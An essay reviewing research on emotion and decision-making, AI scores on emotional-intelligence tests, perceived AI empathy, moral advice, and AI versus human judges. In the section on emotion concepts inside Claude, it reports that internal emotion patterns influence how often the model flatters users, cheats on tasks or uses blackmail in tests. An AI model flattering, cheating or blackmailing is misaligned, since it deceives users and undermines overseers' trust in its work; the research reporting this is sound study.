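2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, stores the link between the situation and the reaction.
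3. When she meets a similar situation, the link triggers the same kind of emotion. Often the body itself doesn't react again, because the brain can take a short cut that Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".
4. The emotion marks an option as good or bad before she has worked out its consequences, which leaves her fewer options to think about.

On this account, Elliot could reason about each option, but none felt better or worse than the others, so he had no good way to stop deliberating.

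Damasio and his colleagues, led by Antoine Bechara, designed the Iowa Gambling Task to test the hypothesis. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Every card pays money, but some also carry a penalty.

| Decks | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
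|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the starting money. Healthy players usually try the high-paying decks first and then move towards C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept returning to A and B, despite normal intelligence and memory.

In 1997, Bechara and his colleagues also measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more just before reaching for a bad deck, and they started avoiding those decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients never developed this reaction. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. If these findings are right, knowing which option is better isn't always enough to make somebody choose it.

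### What the players knew

In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim about healthy players. They argued that players can learn how the game works early on, so they don't need an unconscious emotional signal to play well. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains, they thought Bechara's open-ended questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. Their own questionnaire asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating, and estimate the deck's average win, average loss, net result and number of losses in ten cards. When asked these questions, players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better.

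This removes the best evidence that emotion guides people's choices before they know which decks are bad. It doesn't explain why some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, but there is another possible explanation. The bad decks pay well at first, so a player has to give up an early preference once the penalties begin. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, and patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble unlearning a preference rather than lack a bodily signal.

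*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports the defenders' reply that other kinds of data also support the hypothesis. The defenders add that Damasio's critics assume somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning, when the markers could also work alongside conscious knowledge. That is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the gambling task a weaker test, because a player who knows the odds would choose the same decks whether or not they felt nervous.

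The body's role is the most doubtful part of Damasio's account. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that there is overwhelming evidence against bodily reactions having an important role in producing emotions, and it rejects Damasio's idea that decisions normally depend on them. Someone could accept this and still think that people need a quick sense of which options are good or bad. That quick sense matters most for AI, because no language model could have what Elliot lost if decisions required bodily reactions, but a machine could have a fast way to evaluate options. Chess programs, which nobody thinks have emotions, do something similar when they score each position and stop examining poor lines of play.

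### When emotion makes judgement worse

An older view is that emotion mainly distorts judgement. A 2005 experiment by Bechara and Damasio, with Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein and Hanna Damasio, supports it. Players started with $20, and in each of 20 rounds they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win and nothing for a loss. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet every time, which carried only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

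Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in 84% of rounds and finished with $25.70 on average. Healthy players bet in 58% and finished with $22.80, partly because they became more cautious after losing. Some of these patients had damage in much the same region as the patients who did badly at the Iowa task.

These results are compatible because past losses help predict future ones in only one of the two games. In the Iowa task, a deck that has cost a lot of money will probably cost more. Coin tosses are independent, so the fear that follows a loss contains no information about the next toss. Emotion can serve as a rapid summary of experience, so whether it improves judgement or misleads it depends on how closely the future resembles the past.

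Empathy has a similar weakness. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's argument that human empathy is limited and biased, since people feel more for those close to them than for strangers. This bias helps a parent, but it can be a problem for someone dividing aid between two villages or for a judge who sympathises with only one side.

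### AI on tests of emotional intelligence

The most thorough comparison of AI and people on emotional reasoning is by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave six language models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists had developed for people. Each model took each test ten times. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The researchers compared the models' average scores with those of the people on whom the tests' designers had first tried them:

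| Test | What the test-taker has to choose | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion that fits a situation | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective response to an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Helpful ways to think about a setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | How to deal with another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

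Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. All six models beat the human average on every test.

This comparison is with the average test-taker, not a therapist or a diplomat, and many of the human participants were undergraduates. The size of the models' lead is also uncertain. In later studies by Schlegel and colleagues, adults recruited online averaged 62% on the original tests, two of which were shortened. The models would still be well ahead of that group, but by less.

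The models might also have seen some of the questions in training, because the STEM, STEU and GEMOK questions are available online. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because copyright protects the GECo Regulation questions and the models' lead on that test was as large as on any other. Schlegel and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests. Raters found 88% of its scenarios not very similar to any of the originals, and 467 people who took both versions found them equally difficult on average, but the difficulty of some individual tests changed considerably. People scored 93% on ChatGPT's version of the STEM, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68%. The model could write plausible questions about emotions, but it couldn't reliably judge how hard people would find them.

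High scores on these tests show that a model can identify the answer that psychologists and other experts consider right. In one GECo question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting. The test-taker chooses from five responses, and a theory of conflict management determines which is correct. A real colleague might say he was fine, or might be more angry than sad, and the person responding would have to think of what to do without a list of options. The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, and the right response to a crying colleague may be different elsewhere.

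People often know how to respond well but fail to do it because they are tired, busy or upset themselves, a problem that models may not have. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that AI could be more consistent. If so, it would have an advantage in emotional reasoning partly because it lacks some of the states that affect how people respond. However, the tests did not measure behaviour in long, difficult conversations.

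### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can look for steering states more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can read and change the model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who experienced each of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. This produced a vector for each emotion, a pattern of activity that represents the emotion whatever the story is about.

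The patterns also appeared in texts that didn't name the emotion. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the dose in the sentence changed how strong the patterns were. This suggests that they depend on what a situation means and not just on emotional words.

To find out whether these patterns affect choices, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair. They used the answers to give each activity a score under Elo, the chess rating system. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" pattern was stronger as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" pattern was stronger (−0.74).

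A correlation could arise without the patterns having any effect, so the researchers next added them artificially while the model read descriptions of half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Sofroniew and colleagues report that such patterns also influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or uses blackmail in tests.

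Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience. They also found no lasting internal state corresponding to a mood. The patterns reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a character's or user's, although the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation to keep track of emotions.

This is good evidence that something inside the model steers its choices roughly as emotions steer people's, but weaker evidence that the model has what Elliot lost. People's emotional reactions to options come largely from their own experiences, while the model learned most of its patterns from what people have written about their lives and about fictional characters. A novelist can also write a desperate character without being desperate. And changing a model's preferences is different from improving them.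 The closest parallel to Damasio's patients would be a model that reasoned as well as before but chose badly after researchers suppressed its emotion patterns.

Neuroscientists may not learn much about people from this work either. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations reveal anything about those in brains. It also describes the practical value of monitoring and adjusting the model's emotional computations, much as a psychiatrist might. This would be useful whether or not the model feels anything.

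### Empathy with and without an AI label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives, and the researchers varied separately who wrote the reply and who the participant was told had written it. Outside raters found that the AI offered more emotional support and less unwanted practical advice. When the labels were accurate, the benefit of the AI's replies and the negative effect of the AI label roughly cancelled out, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

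In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of labeling replies as human or AI by having an AI write them all. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Participants who suspected that the supposed person had used AI also gave lower ratings. Nautilus reports that in one experiment by this group, 40% of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply.

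Telling readers that AI wrote a response doesn't always lower its ratings much. Festor and colleagues asked 641 people to rate advice to somebody facing a possible break-up. Readers thought the AI's advice was better and showed more understanding and concern, whichever label it carried. The advice got its lowest ratings on every measure when it was labelled as AI, but the differences were small and didn't meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had excluded 288 people who couldn't correctly recall their instructions, which included the label, so inattention alone doesn't explain the result. In *Third-party evaluators*, raters also found AI more compassionate than trained crisis responders, even when they knew which responses were AI-written.

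This may be because these raters were judging messages to other people, while the participants in the studies by Yin and Rubin needed support themselves. An onlooker can admire a well-written condolence letter without caring who wrote it. But the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, both accurately labeled. In four experiments, participants chose the human reply between 57% and 62% of the time, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they chose. The pattern was the same in the last experiment, where participants received replies to what they had written about their own lives.

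The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. On a seven-point scale, the AI scored 0.83 points higher for empathy than undergraduate research assistants, but only 0.18 points higher than crisis responders and other writers selected for quality. The AI also had no reliable advantage over good human writers in how authentic its replies seemed or how connected people felt to the writer. The human writers were all strangers, so the experiments don't show how AI compares with a friend.

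### Prejudice, or nobody there to care?

People may mark AI down simply because it is AI. An AI label also lowers ratings of things that have little to do with sympathy. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites studies in which the label lowered people's opinions of paintings and music and made news headlines seem less credible. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated the same advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable when they thought an AI had written it. Wenger and colleagues accept that their result may reflect a more general distrust of algorithms.

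The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argues instead that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows that the other person matters. A friend who sits at a hospital bedside gives up an evening to be there, whereas a chatbot can reply to a million people at once, so its reply doesn't show that any one of them matters to it. In Rubin's studies, the label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, as Perry's view predicts. Most chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) also thought that human and AI empathy differed mainly in sharing feelings and caring, though they valued other parts of what the chatbots offered.

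The evidence on effort gives Perry's view only mixed support. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, but they thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. They may have been judging the length and care of the text, or imagining how much work it would have taken a person to write it.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and not all of the penalty is prejudice. Someone who believes that an AI can't care about her can reasonably rate its message as less caring, just as she would if she learned that a friend had copied his message from a website. It would be prejudice to mark down a quality she can judge from the text itself. In the medical study, the label made no difference to how easy readers found the advice to understand, which is the quality they can most easily judge for themselves.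 The reliability ratings are harder to interpret, because a patient who can't check medical advice has good reason to consider its source.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third label, telling some recipients that the message came from a call-centre worker who was paid to follow a script and would never think about them again. If recipients valued this message as little as one labelled AI, the sender's lack of concern would be a better explanation than hostility to machines.

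Even if people value empathy only from someone who cares, they could be wrong to. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy for a child does not become worthless because the child doubts that it is genuine. This is a good argument against judging the value of empathy by opinion surveys, but it doesn't show that AI empathy is equally valuable, because the parent does care. A better argument for AI empathy is based on its effects. If a lonely person feels comforted at three in the morning, when no friend is awake, that is a real benefit whatever produced the message.

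Being comforted is different from being cared about, though. The evidence so far suggests that AI already comforts people better in short written messages than most strangers do, and it can improve further. But a better-written message won't satisfy someone who wants another being to care what happens to her. Making the AI more capable would not remove that disadvantage.

It would disappear if the AI did care. Wenger and colleagues assume that AI has no emotional experience, but none of these experiments tested that, and the patterns inside Claude don't settle it. An AI's own statements are poor evidence, because a model trained on what people write about their feelings would learn to write the same way whether or not it had feelings.

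## Can an AI be better than people at judging what is right or worthwhile?

We can judge an AI's chess by whether it wins and its forecasts by whether they come true, but we have no agreed way to score its value judgements, even once we know how things turned out. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother, who stole money from their mother. If she forgives him and they become close again, someone who thinks she owed it to her mother to stay angry can accept that this happened and still think she was wrong to forgive him.

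Without an answer key for questions of right and wrong, nobody can count how many an AI gets correct and compare the total with a person's. This makes it equally hard to show that AI is better or worse than people at such judgements.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Suppose closing a bus route will leave 40 elderly people unable to reach a doctor. To conclude that the council ought to keep the route, one has to add a premise, such as that councils ought to prevent this kind of hardship. More facts about the route won't supply that premise. A councillor who thinks public money should go to services that most residents use can accept the forecast and still vote to close the route.

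Some philosophers think facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones sincerely says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics usually reply that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that people ought to keep their promises.

If Hume is right, an AI that knew every fact would be far better than the council at predicting the effects of the closure, but not automatically better at deciding how much spending a given hardship justifies. But people often disagree about drug laws or school exams partly because they expect different results, and an accurate forecast could still end that part of the disagreement.

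### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom made a related claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore be a brilliant engineer and economist and use those skills only to calculate more digits of pi. Greater intelligence would help it calculate more digits, but wouldn't by itself give it a different final goal. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't predict which goals real AI systems will have.

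The main objection comes from moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists add that nobody can fully understand such a truth without being moved by it. On their view, a sufficiently intelligent machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would discover that the digits are not worth more than people's lives, and it would change its goal. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He makes no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants, yet his preference seems irrational. If preferences can be irrational, perhaps a very intelligent mind would give up the irrational ones.

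Bostrom replies that such a mind might lack something philosophers call rationality and still be extremely good at planning. This answers the objection for his own definition of intelligence, which is the one that matters for how powerful a machine could become. The realist may still be right that the machine would lack a kind of understanding. But the claim that moral understanding always motivates is doubtful, because many people sincerely believe they should give more to charity and don't.

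Even if Bostrom is right, an AI could still judge moral questions very well. An atheist can be an expert on canon law, and a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could likewise work out which verdict a wise and well-informed person would reach. Whether it would act on that verdict depends on its goals.

### What "better" could mean

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts for a judgement to get right. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism.

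If there are moral truths, the better judge is the one who gets more of them right. An AI could be better in this sense without anybody being able to confirm it. Similarly, some historians are better than others at inferring what a Roman emperor said in private, even when nobody can check. But historians occasionally find a lost document that shows whose methods work, and moral philosophers have nothing equivalent.

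If there are no moral truths, "cruelty is wrong" may express an attitude instead of stating a fact, and no judge is more accurate than another about basic values. An AI could still serve a person's values better than that person does. If a donor wants to reduce animal suffering but gives to a charity that achieves nothing, an AI that directs him to an effective one gives good advice by his standards. Someone who doesn't share them could reasonably think it poor advice.

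On another view, a moral judgement is right for someone if they would endorse it after learning the relevant facts, hearing the best objections and taking time to think. Moral judgement is then partly a matter of predicting what someone would endorse, so an AI could be better at it than the person themselves. Researchers could test this over short periods, for example by having an AI predict how a woman's opinion of assisted dying will change after a month of reading and discussion, then asking her again when the month ends.

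But whether she came to support assisted dying might depend on which side's arguments she read first. In that case, there is no single view she would reach on reflection. An AI that predicted her view and also chose what she read could make its own prediction come true.

### Comparisons that don't need a scoring key

Some parts of moral judgement can be compared even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. The hospital could compare advisers on the following:

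- Factual knowledge: whether the adviser knows each patient's chances of survival with and without the transplant.
- Consistency: whether it gives the same advice when the question describes the patients in the opposite order.
- Impartiality: whether its advice stays the same when the patients' names, races or incomes change.
- Noticing relevant considerations: whether it asks how long each patient has waited, or sees that one of them could have a living donor.
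- Quality of argument: whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and whether it answers the best objection.

An adviser needs more than consistency and impartiality. A rule that always gives a donor liver to the taller patient is consistent and doesn't depend on race or income. The obvious objection is that height is irrelevant, but deciding what is relevant is partly a value judgement. Doctors agree that height shouldn't count, but they disagree about whether a patient should get lower priority for having damaged his own liver by drinking.

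The evidence on consistency is mixed. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than people's. However, *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable, because changing the question format could change the conclusion. Both results can be correct, since a model can answer the same wording consistently but change its answer when the question is reworded, which a user who asks only once would not discover.

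### Moral advice and its ratings

Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate pairs of short answers explaining why certain acts were or weren't wrong, one written by GPT-4 and the other by a person. Participants didn't know a computer was involved, and they rated GPT-4's answers higher on nearly every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. When told afterwards that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict, perhaps because it was better written.

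Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a stronger point of comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

Salinas et al. (2026) used expert raters, though on legal questions instead of moral ones. Law professors rated answers to students' questions and preferred those from language models over those from other professors. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. These ratings are better evidence than the general public's opinions because law professors can spot mistakes about the law. Moral questions have no group of experts whose competence everybody accepts in the same way.

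High ratings do not prove that an adviser is wise. Raters have to judge advice by their own values, so they tend to reward advice they already agree with. In a society that accepted slavery, an adviser who correctly condemned it would have received poor ratings. Raters also respond to style, so language models may get high ratings partly because they write confidently and fluently about almost anything.

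An experiment with a Polish legal exam shows how misleading style can be. Several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of test questions correctly when it could look up legal materials, but examiners gave its written judgment 37 points out of 100. They thought it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" and found basic errors of legal logic. When another language model did the grading, its marks differed greatly from the examiners'. GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models may write much better judgments. But a moral argument can also look sound until someone reads it carefully, and participants in a rating study have little reason to read that closely.

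For some legal questions, ordinary opinion at least partly determines the right answer. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, for instance to decide whether a driver was careless. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study of whether chatbots make these judgements as people do. The study found that they did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others. If "reasonable" only meant what most people consider reasonable, an AI could predict the majority's answer better than any individual, but it could never judge what is reasonable better than the majority. Most moral questions are different, because the majority can be wrong about them.

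### AI and human judges on the same cases

Courts offer a closer comparison because judges must apply rules, which often yields a right answer, and sometimes weigh values, which doesn't. Researchers have also given AI models the same cases as real judges.

The first of these cases was a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges to spend 55 minutes on it. The briefs focused on a single issue of law. Spamann and Kloehn varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent, and whether legally irrelevant details about the defendant's character made him seem sympathetic. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

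The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o under almost the same conditions. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, which was the opposite of the result for judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did.

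In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic details but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

### A second experiment, without the sympathy

*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's 2026 follow-up, used an experiment about a car accident from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to the accident. They varied where it happened, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to follow a rule or a looser standard. The French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the two legal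 tests. Wyoming courts follow the rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow the standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which here was the state where both parties lived.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each participant reached the legally correct result:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
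|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges did about as well as chance, but they may still have been following a pattern. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident instead. A judge who always did that would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong, scoring 50% if the cases are evenly divided. However, the judges weren't that consistent, and their decisions were hard to predict even under the Wyoming rule.

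Sympathy can't explain these results, because neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side. The judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs, whichever side was more sympathetic. So the common summary that AI follows the law while human judges are swayed by sympathy fits the war-crimes experiment but not the accident experiment.

The second experiment also casts doubt on the idea that language models are inherently strict. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout departed from the law about as often as the judges did. Few people would attribute this to wise discretion in the models, so a score near 50% is not evidence that a judge is wise.

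### Is mercy an error?

Whether GPT-4o or the judges did better in the war-crimes case depends on what a judge's job is. If it is to apply the law without regard to who the defendant is, the model did better and the judges made serious errors. If it includes softening the law when it would be too harsh on a particular person, the model failed at part of the job. Repeating the experiment with more judges wouldn't settle this, because people who disagree about the job can accept the same results. Posner and Saran conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have argued over for centuries.

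Posner and Saran favour the judges. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they argue that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would lead to bad results. They also point out that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as students did, and argue that the model must therefore be worse than professional judges unless students are better judges than professionals.

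Posner and Saran's conclusion doesn't follow, because experienced judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses and running trials but still worse at ignoring whether they like the defendant. The conclusion assumes that the judges' greater sympathy is part of what makes them better, which is the point in dispute. The accident experiment makes that assumption harder to defend, because sympathy didn't affect the decisions of its 61 judges, who were also experienced professionals.

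The judges in the war-crimes case also may not have been showing mercy. The 45-point difference between the likeable and unlikeable defendants could equally reflect harshness towards the unlikeable one. Mercy is easiest to defend when a judge is choosing a sentence, but this appeal turned on a question of law, and the answer shouldn't depend on who the defendant is. A judge who openly departs from a rule gives her reasons so that a higher court can review them, whereas these judges gave reasons other than mercy.

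Cynthia Norton, chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, describes a more open approach in her conversation with Nancy Rapoport, a law professor. When the law compels a result she dislikes, Norton follows it, but she may explain her objection in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. An AI judge could be told to do the same.

A human judge's best advantage over current AI may be the ability to give weight to both law and justice. Katz and Zamir found that people balanced the two, while models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking a model to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made it somewhat less strict, but it remained much more rigid than people. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have all had more capable successors, and nobody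 has shown that this kind of rigidity is permanent.

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country that gives all its cases to an extremely predictable AI judge. He argues that anyone who finds this dystopian can't be a textualist, someone who thinks judges should apply the words of a law instead of their own sense of justice. In his view, predictability is textualism's only guiding value, so textualists have no basis for objecting on moral grounds. But a textualist could also care about democracy, and object that someone accountable to the public should interpret the words of elected legislators. Current models would also have to become more stable to be as predictable as Kieffaber's argument requires.

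Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents the opposite view, that no computation can replace judgement when the law depends on values that people are still contesting. Eric Alston and William Lehr identify three kinds of case where this happens: those that lawmakers never anticipated, those with clear facts that fall near the edge of a vague standard, and those that require weighing things with no common measure. These are the hardest cases for AI, but if the existing law and facts don't determine an answer, human judges can't derive one from them either. A judge who decides such a case is partly making a choice on society's behalf, which may be a reason to want a person to decide but isn't evidence that a person would decide better.

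Posner raised further doubts about AI judges in an April 2026 lecture. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that AI learns the "official story" in published opinions, not what actually influences judges, and that the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Both points are fair, but the judges in the war-crimes experiment also gave reasons that left out what had apparently influenced them. Posner wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case is so close that it could go either way.

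### Will AI's philosophy lag behind its technology?

The lack of a scoring key may also affect how fast AI improves at moral questions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose b-money proposal was a forerunner of Bitcoin, has argued for years on the forum LessWrong that AI may speed up technology much more than philosophy. His concern can be set out as follows:

1. Engineers can find out whether a new battery works by testing it. Philosophers have no such test, and they still disagree about questions that Plato discussed.
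2. Developers train AI most effectively on tasks where they can check the answers.
3. In philosophy, they mostly have to reward answers that people find convincing, which may teach a model to be convincing instead of right.
4. AI will therefore give people powerful new technology before it can help them decide how to use it.

The delay would matter because new technology raises new moral questions. If companies can run a billion digital minds before anyone knows whether such minds can suffer, they could cause enormous harm without intending to. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai adds that nobody understands very well how people make progress in philosophy, so nobody can write down the method for a machine to follow.

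Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, discusses a similar problem in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Experiments can test some of this work, but the rest consists of arguments about how future systems might behave, which people have to evaluate much as they evaluate philosophy. Carlsmith thinks this conceptual work is harder to hand over to AI safely because people may not notice subtle mistakes in it.

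One reply is that philosophers can check more than Dai's argument implies. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers soon agreed, without any experiment, that the theory failed. An AI that found equally good counterexamples to current moral theories would be making progress that people could recognise. However, counterexamples are more useful for showing that a theory is false than for showing which one is true, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement for the theory Gettier refuted.

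Another reply is that human philosophers learned their subject without an answer key, so a machine can too, particularly one that has read nearly everything they wrote. This is a good reason to expect AI to match a competent philosopher. It is a weaker reply to Dai, because AI could match philosophers while far surpassing engineers, which would still create the gap he worries about.

People could also have one AI model look for flaws in another's argument, a kind of help Carlsmith discusses. This works only if people can recognise a real flaw when the model points it out. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which gives some reason to doubt that they can. But the participants were members of the public in fifteen-minute conversations, and philosophers with months to study an argument should do better.

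The size of any lag is hard to measure because the test would need the same scoring key that training lacks. Past changes in moral opinion could partly substitute for one. Developers could collect texts written before 1700, remove the few that condemned slavery, such as a 1688 petition by Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, train a model on the rest, and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. There may be too little text from that period to train a capable model, and the test assumes that later generations were right, though hardly anyone now disputes that they were right about slavery. A model that passed would have gone beyond the moral opinions of the people it learned from, which ratings by its contemporaries could not establish.

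## Why do people reject AI judgements that are more accurate than their own, and accept others that are not?

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a simple method for predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole. For each of 3,000 prisoners in Illinois, he took 21 facts, such as the crime, the sentence and the prisoner's age, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

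The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and statistical ones in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while statistical or mechanical prediction combines it using a fixed rule, so the same information always gives the same answer. The statistical method did at least as well in every comparison.

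Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later analysed 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier count by Grove and Meehl, the formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. Experts often had more information than the formula, and never less. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after reading their files and interviewing them. An equation using only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

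Formulas are more accurate than people partly because people apply their own rules inconsistently. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to each of 29 clinicians' judgements of patients' personality tests. Each equation only imitated its clinician, yet it predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician did.

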